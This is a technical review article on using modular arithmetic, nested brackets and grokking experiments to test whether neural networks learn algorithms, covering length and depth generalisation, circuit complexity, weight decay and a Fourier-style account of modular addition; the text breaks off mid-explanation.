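# Modular arithmetic and nested brackets as tests of whether neural networks learn algorithms

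## What the tasks are and why they can tell an algorithm from a pattern

Modular arithmetic and bracket matching are small computing tasks whose rules fit in a few lines. Since the early 1990s, researchers have trained neural networks on such tasks to find out what a network learns from examples. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the formula's outputs match a set of worked examples. The network may match them by carrying out the computation that produced them or by storing them one by one. It may also follow a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution (inputs like those in training) without carrying out the intended computation.

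The rule for adding modulo 5 is simple enough to write down, so an experimenter can test whether a network has learned it by choosing inputs on which the rule works but stored examples and shortcuts fail. This is hard to test for translation or conversation because nobody can write down the intended computation.

### Remainders and brackets

Modular reduction replaces a number by its remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 5, the number 6 becomes 1, 13 becomes 3 and −1 becomes 4. To evaluate ((2+4)×(3−1)) modulo 5, one works from the inside out. The bracket 2+4 comes to 6, which reduces to 1. The bracket 3−1 comes to 2, and 1×2 gives the answer, 2. Anyone who ignores the brackets and multiplies before adding, as schools teach, gets 2+4×3−1 = 13 and answers 3. (One expression does not expose every mistake, though. Working strictly from left to right gives 6, then 18,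 then 17, and 17 also leaves 2. With only five possible answers a wrong method is often right by luck, so a test needs many expressions.)

Reducing modulo 5 after every step is allowed because the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers combined. If a = a′ + 5k and b = b′ + 5m, then a + b = a′ + b′ + 5(k + m), and a×b equals a′×b′ plus a multiple of 5. The same goes for subtraction. Every intermediate result is therefore a digit from 0 to 4, and a single digit can replace a bracket once it has been evaluated. Expressions of any length use the same ten symbols (five digits, three operators, two brackets). In ordinary arithmetic, longer expressions produce larger numbers, and a network may fail on them simply because its training data contained no numbers that large.

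Taking the remainder only at the end also takes more memory than taking it after every symbol. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) show this for parity in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Computing parity means deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, which is addition modulo 2. A network that reduces after every symbol needs one bit, however long the string. A network that counts the ones and reduces only at the end may have to hold a number as large as t after t symbols. That takes log₂(t+1) bits, which eventually exceeds any fixed precision. It must also learn the remainder function, which is hard to approximate because it jumps periodically.

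The nesting depth of an expression is the largest number of brackets open at the same time, which is 2 in the example above. Strings of brackets alone can be measured the same way, and the correctly matched ones form a Dyck language. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) uses Dyck-(k, D) for the language of matched strings that have k kinds of bracket and never nest deeper than D. Depth and length can vary separately. The expressions (1+(2+(3+4))) and ((1+2)+(3+4)) both have 13 symbols, but their depths are 3 and 2. A fully bracketed expression with n digits has 4n−3 symbols, and with nine digits its depth can be anything from 4 to 8.

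Compositional generalisation means getting new combinations right by applying known operations to known parts. A network could demonstrate this by correctly evaluating ((2+4)×(3−1)) for the first time after being exposed to 2+4, 3−1 and 1×2 in other expressions. Whether a correct answer is evidence of compositional generalisation depends on what else could have produced it.

### What a half-right computation earns

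Suppose a network adds a list of digits modulo 5 but leaves out one digit, X. If the other digits sum to c modulo 5, the true answer is c + X modulo 5. If X is uniform (each of 0 to 4 equally likely) and independent of the other digits, then each possible answer t has probability 1/5, because exactly one value of X, t − c modulo 5, produces it. Computing c correctly therefore doesn't help the network predict the answer. Its expected accuracy can't exceed 20%, the same as guessing, whether it misses one digit out of 300 or all 300.

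Accuracy is unusually informative on this task. If a network scores 90% on sums of uniformly random digits modulo 5, its output must depend on every digit for most inputs.

The argument holds when the missing digit is equally likely to take any value and the network has no information about it. If the digit were 0 half of the time, a network that ignored it would be right half of the time. With some moduli, a little information about every digit also helps. Modulo 6, a network that registers only whether each number is odd or even can work out whether the answer is odd or even, and so scores 1/3 instead of 1/6. A prime modulus such as 5 allows no coarser sum of this kind.

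*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of this kind in groups, which are sets with a reversible operation that generalises addition modulo m. In one group of 60 elements, small transformers that had to name the product of 128 elements without intermediate steps scored 1/4, far above the 1/60 expected from random guessing. A network would score exactly 1/4 if it computed the part of the product that does not depend on the order of the elements and then guessed among the four remaining candidates.

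Multiplication makes the answer much easier to guess. The product of two uniform digits modulo 5 is non-zero only if both digits are non-zero, which happens with probability (4/5)² = 16/25. The answer is therefore 0 with probability 9/25, or 36%, and each other answer has probability 16%. A network that always outputs 0 beats the nominal 20% without using its input. For a product of ten digits, the same constant answer is right 89% of the time. In a bracketed expression, if one factor equals 0, the other doesn't affect the product, even if it is a bracket a hundred symbols long.

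Minimum and maximum are worse still. Both occur in ListOps, a task of evaluating nested lists of digits with operations such as minimum, maximum and sum modulo 10. Suppose a network has to find the maximum of five digits drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, but it ignores one and answers with the largest of the other four. It is wrong only when the ignored digit is larger than all the others, which happens about 15% of the time, so it scores about 85%. If it ignored one digit in a sum modulo 10, it would score only 10%. Tasks with products, minima and maxima are still usable as tests, but a network's score on them has to be compared with the best known shortcut's score on the same inputs.

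### Held-out pairs, longer inputs, deeper inputs

The training distribution sets the probability of each length, digit and bracket pattern in the training examples. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, for instance, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) drew each length from 1 to 40 with equal probability and generated new sequences throughout training. A network that is highly accurate on new sequences from the same distribution cannot simply have memorized the longer ones, since there are about 95 trillion sequences of twenty digits modulo 5. But it may still have learned a shortcut that works up to length 40. To detect such a shortcut, experimenters test the network on inputs that the training distribution could never have produced.

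In a held-out-pair test, the experimenter writes out the full table of an operation, such as a + b modulo a prime, trains the network on part of the table and tests it on the rest. Memorizing the training entries does not supply the missing ones, so correct answers on those show that the network has found a regularity that connects entries. That regularity can be modest. Because a + b = b + a, a network that has learned only to ignore order can get 4 + 3 from 3 + 4, which is enough to answer about half of the missing entries if the experimenter withholds a random half of the table. Researchers first described grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become near perfect, in this kind of test. All inputs have the same length, so the test does not measure whether the network can apply the operation repeatedly.

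Testing a network on inputs longer than any it saw in training helps show whether it has learned an algorithm. Success, called length generalisation, suggests that the network has a step it can repeat as often as the input requires. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on inputs up to length 40 and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the network may lack the rule or may have it in a form that breaks down at unfamiliar positions. Delétang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell slightly with length in some networks they counted as successful, which they attributed to small numerical errors that accumulate from step to step. Success at length 500 also does not prove that a network would succeed at length 5,000.

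Depth generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs nested more deeply than any seen in training. It depends on memory, because every open bracket can leave a partial result to be stored until the bracket closes, and a network that can store three partial results may not be able to store six. Randomly generated expressions tend to get deeper as they get longer, so an experiment that increases both cannot show which one caused the errors. Comparing expressions of equal length but different depth isolates the effect of depth.

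Chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 20% for five equally likely answers and 50% for parity. The seed is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights, and the same network trained from different seeds can end up behaving very differently. Delétang and colleagues trained each type of network from ten seeds at three learning rates and reported the best run, because they considered this a better indication of whether the architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. On their bracketed modulo-5 task, a network with a stack reached 96.1% in its best run and averaged 75.8% over seeds. The average is evidence of whether training usually finds the rule. The best figure is also slightly inflated, because they picked the run by its score on the test lengths themselves.

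### Networks, machines and circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind present-day language models, turns each symbol (or token) into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with larger weights for vectors that match better. A small network then transforms each position separately. Each layer processes all positions together, which makes training fast but also means that the number of consecutive steps equals the number of layers, however long the input is. A model can take more steps by writing out intermediate work before its answer, known as a chain of thought, since every token it writes brings another pass through the layers.

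Attention by itself does not depend on the order of its inputs, so it cannot distinguish 4−2 from 2−4. A positional encoding adds the order information. The original design adds to each vector a pattern of sines and cosines that depends on the position, while later designs encode the distance between two positions. On inputs longer than any in training, these encodings take values that did not occur in training, and Delétang and colleagues suspect that this is a main reason their transformers generalised badly to longer inputs.

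A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a vector, called its state, after each one. In the simplest version, the new state is tanh(Wx + Uh + b), where x is the current token's vector, h is the old state, and W, U and b are weights. Gated versions, the LSTM and the GRU, add learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept. The number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the input, which suits tasks that need a running total but slows training. A linear recurrent network makes the new state a linear function of the old one, which allows training to run in parallel.

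The theory of computation provides idealised machines to compare these networks with. A finite-state machine reads symbols one by one and stores only its current state, which is one of a finite number. A fixed table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. For a sum modulo 5, the states are the five remainders, and reading a 3 in state 4 leads to state 2. State tracking means updating the current state correctly after every symbol. If the expression also contains products, the machine must also store the value of the unfinished term and the last operator, which takes more states but still a fixed number.

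A stack is a memory in which only the item stored last can be read or removed. A finite-state machine with a stack can evaluate expressions with nested brackets. At each opening bracket, it stores the unfinished calculation from outside that bracket on the stack, and at the matching closing bracket, it retrieves that calculation. It evaluates ((2+4)×(3−1)) modulo 5 as follows, where "blank" means that no calculation is waiting outside the bracket.

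| Symbols read | Value in hand | Stack afterwards (top item last) |
|---|---|---|
| ( ( | none | blank, blank |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | blank, blank |
| ) | 1 | blank |
| × ( | none | blank, "1 ×" |
| 3 − 1 | 2 | blank, "1 ×" |
| ) | 1 × 2 = 2 | blank |
| ) | 2 | empty |

If the depth never exceeds some limit D, a machine without a stack can imitate this by having a separate state for everything the stack could contain. Each stack item is either blank or one of five values joined to one of three operators, which makes 16 possibilities. The machine therefore needs on the order of 16^D states, which is 4,096 for depth 3 and almost 17 million for depth 6. A network that has built such a table for the depths in its training data has no states for the next depth, so it is important to test on deeper inputs.

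These machines fit recurrent networks better than transformers, since a transformer does not read its input step by step. Transformers are more naturally compared with circuits, which are arrangements of simple logical gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) set out the relevant classes in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length. Their gates can read any number of inputs and include majority gates, which check whether at least half of their inputs are 1. NC1 allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length.

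TC0 lies within NC1, and most theorists believe it is smaller, though nobody has proved it. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) adds that NC1 covers everything a finite-state machine can recognise, but whether TC0 does too is an open question. One pass through a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of bits in each of its numbers is fixed or grows logarithmically with the input length, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

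A finite-state machine with one state per remainder can compute a flat modular sum of any length. So can a TC0 circuit, because TC0 includes circuits with gates that test whether their inputs sum to 0 modulo a constant. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a recurrent network or a transformer getting the sum right. But a task with few states isn't always easy for a transformer. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers did two tasks with 60 states each, without intermediate steps. On sums modulo 60, they were still accurate with 128 numbers. On products in a group called A5, whose elements are rearrangements of five objects and where order matters throughout, their accuracy fell to chance. Deeper networks handled longer products. Accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, but was still 89% at 64 with eight.

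Evaluating brackets nested to unlimited depth requires a stack or something equivalent. Strobl and colleagues report a result by Feng and others that evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo a prime is at least as hard as any problem in the circuit class NC1, so no transformer can do it in a single pass for all lengths unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. This obstacle disappears when depth has a fixed limit, because a circuit can evaluate the brackets one level at a time, with a constant number of steps for each level. A transformer may therefore use a sound method on shallow expressions but have too few layers to apply it to deep ones.

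### From the debate on compositionality to five tests

The question behind these experiments predates the networks they test. Linguists and philosophers hold that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how the parts combine, a principle Barbara Partee stated in its often-quoted form in 1995. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued against neural networks as models of the mind on related grounds. They argued that people who understand some sentences can therefore understand others built from the same pieces, an ability that a dictionary of whole sentences would not give them. Researchers disagreed for decades about whether trained networks have this ability, partly because they used the same name for different things they were testing.

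Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, studied the question using an arithmetic language, in which every expression has an exact meaning. The language consists of the integers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets, with no modulus. They trained networks on 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers) and tested them on expressions with up to nine numbers. A gated recurrent network with only 15 units in its state did surprisingly well, though its error grew with expression length. Simple recurrent networks seemed to find no principled solution.

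The extended study, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), shows how much the random seed matters. Of eight networks that were given the bracket structure instead of having to infer it, six compared pairs of expressions with 98 to 99% accuracy and two did no better than chance.

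Without a modulus, a network can get partial credit for an answer that is close. The experimenters scored the recurrent networks by the squared distance from the true value. If the numbers are uniform, a network that ignores one of nine still accounts for eight ninths of the variation in the answer. The brackets are also easier to handle than they seem. With only plus and minus, a bracket can only flip signs, since 5−(2−3) equals 5−2+3. A network can therefore keep one running total and a record of the signs without evaluating any bracket separately.

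The gated network seems to have kept roughly this kind of running total. The experimenters trained linear models, called diagnostic classifiers, to recover intermediate values from the network's state. On expressions with nine numbers, the recovered running totals had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the values produced by evaluating the innermost brackets first. But the match was poor on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, and the network itself did much worse on those. A running total is not enough for benchmarks that include multiplication, because a multiplication can follow a closing bracket. In 1+(2+4)×3, for example, the 3 must multiply the bracket's value but not the 1.

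In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) split the disputed notion of compositionality into five separate tests. The task is to carry out nested string-editing commands. For example, "repeat A B C" yields A B C A B C. They trained a recurrent, a convolutional and a transformer network three times each, without tuning them for the task, and present the scores to illustrate the tests, not to judge the architectures.

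| Test | What it asks | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | Are new inputs from the training distribution right? | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Are pairs of commands never seen together right? | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Are inputs with more commands than in training right? | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity | Does the output stay the same when a synonym replaces a command? | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
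| Localism | Does the output stay the same when the network must evaluate inner parts first? | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | Does the network apply the rule to exceptions during training? | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The scores in the substitutivity row are for synonyms that occurred as often as the original command and in similar places. When a synonym appeared only in the simplest inputs, the scores fell to 0.60, 0.58 and 0.90.

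The systematicity test resembles the held-out-pair test, and the productivity test resembles the length test. The productivity test also varied nesting depth together with length. Training inputs averaged 3.9 levels of nesting and never exceeded 8, while test inputs averaged 8.2 and went up to 17.

The localism test comes closest to checking the inside-out rule. In arithmetic, 14−(2+3) equals 14−5, and a network that works from the inside out should likewise give the same output when an inner command is replaced by its result. The transformer was 92% accurate on ordinary inputs, but its output stayed the same in only 54% of cases. Part of the mismatch may come from string length rather than a missing rule. In the original inputs, commands took strings of at most five letters, but replacing an inner "repeat" with its result can give the next command a string of ten. The same test in arithmetic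 modulo 5 would avoid this problem, because every bracket reduces to a single digit that the network has seen thousands of times.

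## Completing a modular addition table: the grokking experiments

Evaluating a bracketed expression means carrying out one operation after another, so it helps to know first how a network learns a single operation. The held-out-pair test isolates this case by having a network fill in the missing entries of an operation table.

### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, mostly used tables modulo 97. The addition table has 97² = 9,409 entries, and the division table has 9,312 because division by 0 is undefined. Dividing by b modulo a prime means multiplying by the number whose product with b leaves remainder 1. Modulo 5, for example, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves remainder 1. They also tried subtraction, several polynomials such as x² + y², and applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. In each run, they trained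 the network on a random subset of the entries.

Each number was a single token, not split into digits. Nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12, so the network could learn how numbers relate only from the equations. The network was a transformer with two layers, vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. Most runs lasted 100,000 training steps and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so only weights that keep reducing the error stay large.

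In the best-known run, the network learned division from half of the table. It got nearly all of its training entries right in under 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the held-out entries until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. A delay this long is not typical, because Power and colleagues switched weight decay off and extended the run to a million steps to show how late generalisation can begin.

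The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For the rearrangements, each percentage point of data removed between 30% and 25% raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make training five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training entries hardly changed, and the final test accuracy was still 100%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, so grokking in these experiments occurred mostly when the data were barely sufficient.

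Power and colleagues compared several changes to training and found that weight decay helped most. It required less than half as many training entries as most of the alternatives. Random noise in the training steps also helped, and the learning rate (the size of each step) had to fall within a roughly tenfold range.

Operations in which order doesn't matter, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones in which it does. Division needed about as much data as subtraction because the two are closely related. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 5, for example, 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 4×3 can be calculated by adding exponents to get 2⁵, which leaves remainder 2. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is therefore the same as addition modulo 96 with the numbers relabelled, and division likewise corresponds to subtraction.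 The relabelling makes no difference to a network that receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens.

The network did not generalise on some operations. With x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised its training entries, even when they made up 95% of the table, though Power and colleagues stopped these runs after 100,000 steps. It did generalise on a rule that divides if y is odd and subtracts if y is even.

### Why the network takes so long

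The most common explanation is that two ways of fitting the training entries compete. The network quickly finds a solution that memorises them. A generalising solution takes longer to form but fits the same entries with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, credit this account to Varma and others (2023). It is consistent with the finding that the structure behind the generalising solution forms before test accuracy rises. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a related explanation, based on plots of loss, the measure of error that training reduces, against the overall size of the weights. Large weights can give a low training loss but a high test loss. A network with such weights fits its examples fast, then drifts slowly towards the smaller weights that generalise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also produced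 grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, usually in a weaker form.

Kumar and others (2024) attribute the delay to a change in what the network is learning. Early in training the weights may hardly move from their random starting values. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. It adjusts how much each random feature counts, which can be enough to fit the training entries but does little to connect them with the missing ones. Generalisation starts once the weights have moved far enough to form new features, which can happen without weight decay. How long that takes depends on the scale of the network's outputs, the amount of data and how well the initial features suit the task.

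Prieto and others (2025) pointed to numerical instability. A network gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Once every training answer is right, the network can reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores. In the common 32-bit number format, a term of e⁻¹⁷ (about 0.00000004) is lost to rounding when it is added to 1. So once the right answer's score exceeds each of the others by about 17, the computed loss is exactly zero, and training can stall before the network has generalised. Weight decay would help by keeping the scores small. Numerical instability better explains why some networks never generalise than why others generalise late.

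These accounts disagree about weight decay, and experiments without it suggest that the competition account is incomplete. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) also reports perfect test accuracy without it, using a simple two-layer network trained on 80% of an addition table.

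Hampton, Khan and Khan provide the most detailed evidence in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026). They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, testing all 16 combinations of four settings with ten seeds each. With ordinary weight decay alone, only two of ten networks exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 passes through the data, and those two took 44,100 passes on average. When they removed weight decay but fixed the length of the network's internal vectors and of the output weights for each answer, all ten networks exceeded 95%, after 1,240 passes on average.

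When Hampton and colleagues fixed only the internal vectors and left out weight decay, none of the ten passed. The output weights could then grow without limit, and the scores could grow with them, so this failure fits the explanation that oversized scores stall training. But output scale also matters in the account based on learned features, and Hampton and colleagues note that their comparison cannot separate the geometry of the vectors from the size of the scores. The results show that weight decay is one of several ways to get a network to generalise, but they do not show which of the other two explanations is correct.

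Their longer runs also show that generalisation can be temporary. All 25 two-layer networks with ordinary weight decay passed 95%, but 22 later fell to 95% or below at least once. At the end of training, 23 were above 95%.

### Predicting the length of the delay

If weight decay drives the change from memorising to generalising, its strength should determine how long the change takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this into a formula. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. It has the value V_mem when the network has memorised its training entries and a lower value, V_post, after it has generalised. If V shrinks by a fraction γ at each step, the journey takes about

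(1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

steps, and the law states that the delay is proportional to this number. Since γ grows with the learning rate and with weight decay, doubling either should halve the delay, provided the two values of V stay the same.

Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs, 258 of them on modular addition with one-layer transformers trained on half of the table. In ten runs modulo 97, the delay averaged 1,000 steps and the formula gave 1,251. V shrank by a measured 0.14% per step, more slowly than it would have under weight decay alone, because shrinking each weight by 0.1% shrinks its square by about 0.2%. They treat the shrinkage as faster because they expect only 0.1% from decay alone. Varying the weight decay gave the following results, again modulo 97.

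| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

The failures at the top of the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because those runs ended after 15,000 steps and Power and colleagues had needed far more steps without weight decay. With very strong decay, the weights stay so small that V has no gap to close.

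In the middle range, the law predicts the trend correctly but the proportions only roughly. Increasing weight decay tenfold made training six times shorter. When Truong and colleagues corrected the delay for the measured values of V, the result should have been constant but ranged from 434 to 625. The law fits changes in the learning rate less well. Cutting the rate by a factor of 20 made generalisation take about 120 times as long. The law seems to include real influences on the delay, but not all of them. Measurements taken at the moment of memorisation predicted the delay with an average error of 35%.

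Another 20 runs used modular multiplication, and Truong and colleagues count them as support for the law. They are a weak test, since modular multiplication has largely the same structure as modular addition. The 15 runs on sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of a few relevant bits among many, are more interesting because none showed a delay. The weights were larger at the end of training than at memorisation, and in that case the law predicts no delay.

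### Large tables, small networks

Song and Ye asked how large a network has to be before it groks. They found that networks with enough capacity to memorise their training entries often generalised with no delay, so that capacity is not enough for grokking. They estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 97 has 4,656 entries of about 6.6 bits each, so memorising it should take roughly 39,000 weights.

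Whether a network grokked depended on whether it memorised or generalised faster. For ten primes from 97 to 139 and a wide range of network sizes, Song and Ye measured how long a network took to generalise on division and how long the same network took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation sped up more. Grokking became consistent (a delay in all ten seeds) near the size at which the two times were equal. Ranking the primes by this size gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), though grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

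Their fitted curves also implied that no network size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none that they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. Truong and colleagues saw the same trend in the average delay, which fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127. Both groups trained on half of the table, and half of a larger table contains more examples of each number and takes longer to memorise. The trend therefore agrees with the original finding that more data shortens the delay.

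At the other extreme, some networks cannot memorise. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, built a network whose units raise their input to a fixed power k. At any width, it can compute ma + nb modulo 97 (for small m and n) only if m + n = k. This kind of algebraic criterion correctly predicted the outcome of 99.8% of 585 runs on 39 tasks. The network either learned the task almost at once or failed even on its training entries, and it never grokked. An ordinary network memorised all the tasks and grokked the harder ones. The delay in grokking therefore occurs only if a network can fit the training entries without the rule and does so before it learns the rule.

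### Which tables a network can complete

A preference for small weights helps only if the solution with small weights is also the right one. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when this is true in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and column, such as the table for addition modulo 97. They shuffled the names of that table's rows, columns and answers in ten random ways. The shuffled tables look like noise, and one of them has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial modulo 97, while addition has two. For comparison, they also used random matchings to make other Latin squares of the same size, whose polynomials are just as long.

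All 30 runs on shuffled addition memorised the training entries and then generalised, with a median test accuracy of 100%. All 24 runs on the random squares fitted their training entries but ended with less than 0.14% accuracy on the rest. Guessing would be expected to score 1%, but a network that repeats an answer already present in the same row is always wrong. The length of a formula is evidently a poor guide to what a network can learn. The network of Power and colleagues failed to learn the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, which has three terms.

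Gu and colleagues also prove two theorems about very large tables with a fixed share of the entries visible. For addition modulo m, and for any other finite group in which order does not matter, all solutions with the smallest possible weights get almost every missing entry right. For a Latin square chosen at random, no learner can reliably reach any fixed accuracy above zero, because the visible entries contain too little information about the others. The first theorem describes ideal solutions of a network with one hidden layer, and does not guarantee that training finds one.

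Hwang and Park identify the useful regularity as symmetry. They measured how far a network's predictions violated rules such as a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) during training. They ran each task 20 times, covering six modular operations as well as distances in graphs and comparisons. The networks that went on to reach perfect test accuracy were those whose violations fell below a certain level. Part of this link is unavoidable, since a network that gives only right answers cannot violate the rules of addition. They also report that training methods that encourage symmetry make networks generalise sooner, which is better evidence that symmetry helps cause generalisation.

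### Longer sums, new tasks and two-step questions

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, looked for grokking on tasks that combine several additions. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible sums of two, three, four and five numbers. The networks grokked in all four cases, but the effect weakened as the number of inputs grew. Li and colleagues explain this by the move from fixed to learned features. In their theoretical construction for a simpler network, a sum of k numbers modulo p takes 2^(2k−2) × (p−1) hidden units, so each added number quadruples the number of units needed. If fixed features cannot fit so complicated a function, the network has to learn new ones before it can fit its training entries, which leaves little delay between fitting them and generalizing.

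The experiment does not test this explanation cleanly, because the modulus changed too. It was 97 for two numbers, 31 for three, 11 for four and 5 for five, to keep the tables at roughly similar sizes. As a result, each value appeared in each position in about 48 training entries with two numbers and more than 300 with five. More examples per value could shorten the delay on their own.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks can recombine what they have learned to solve new tasks. Each task is a function ax + by modulo 29 with a different pair of values for a and b, which makes 841 tasks. The network is not given a and b. It gets up to 31 worked examples and must then compute the answer for a new x and y. With few training tasks, a six-layer transformer could at best solve new examples of tasks it had been trained on. With 256 or more, it could solve tasks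 that were not in the training data.

How a network solved these tasks depended on its depth. Two-layer networks relied on finding an earlier example that could be multiplied to give the question. If (2, 3) gives 7, then (4, 6) must give 14. With 31 random examples, a suitable one exists only about 65% of the time. Four-layer networks could also add examples together. If (2, 3) gives 7 and (1, 1) gives 3, then (3, 4) gives 10. With enough examples, the four-layer networks were nearly perfect on new tasks.

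This is real recombination, but the networks learned only when He and colleagues gave every task equal weight in each batch and used the same inputs for all tasks. In six-layer networks with 256 training tasks, the ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded as training continued.

Questions that need two facts in sequence come closer to nested arithmetic. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities linked by 40,000 random facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on many two-step questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?". These questions used only 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

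The network grokked on new questions about the 95% of facts. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9.2% of these new questions right, and it approached perfect accuracy on them after roughly 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on questions that combined two of the remaining facts was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up the first fact (the wife) and its upper layers look up the second (her year of birth), so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact used in the second step. Training does not lead them to store a fact that never appeared in that step. When the task was to compare two people's ages, the network could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and it did generalise to facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

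One remedy is to use the same weights in every layer, so that both steps share one copy of the facts. He, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), and after about a million training steps the network could combine facts it had only seen separately. They then taught it 2,000 new facts. The network could immediately use a new fact in the first step, but when the second step needed one, it found the right intermediate entity and failed to give the right answer. Fixing this took either another long period of training or many more examples. So even after grokking, the network had not learned a general procedure for looking up one fact after another.

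They also produced a network with a typical grokking curve that never found the intermediate entity. They had trained it on extra two-step questions that used the remaining facts only in the second step. It did well on the original test but could not combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the method a network uses.

### Same length, same form

Every input from an addition table contains two numbers in the same two positions, so a network that completes the table never has to add a third number to a result, store a partial result while it works on a bracket, or decide which operation comes first. The five-number sums of Li and colleagues have the same limitation, because the networks never received a sixth number.

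A correct answer also doesn't show that the network could use that answer as an input. To evaluate (2+4)×3 modulo 5 in one pass, a transformer has to work out that 2+4 leaves 1 and then multiply 1 by 3 in a later layer. A network that has learned both tables perfectly can still fail if the later layer lacks the multiplication table or cannot read the result of the addition, much as happened with the two-step questions. Only expressions with more than one operation can reveal this failure.

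## What a network computes when it adds modulo a prime

A network that fills in the missing entries of an addition table must have found some regularity, but its score does not show which one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units, or neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they used the network's weights to work out that it was adding by means of trigonometry.

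### Adding by turning

If the numbers modulo 5 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step of 1 is a turn of 72°, so 4 is at 288° and 3 is at 216°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, adding the angles also does the modular reduction, with no separate step.

The network adds modulo 113 in the same way, but on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, which is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around it. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

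1. The input vectors supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of two points on the circle.
2. Attention and the neurons combine them into the coordinates of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
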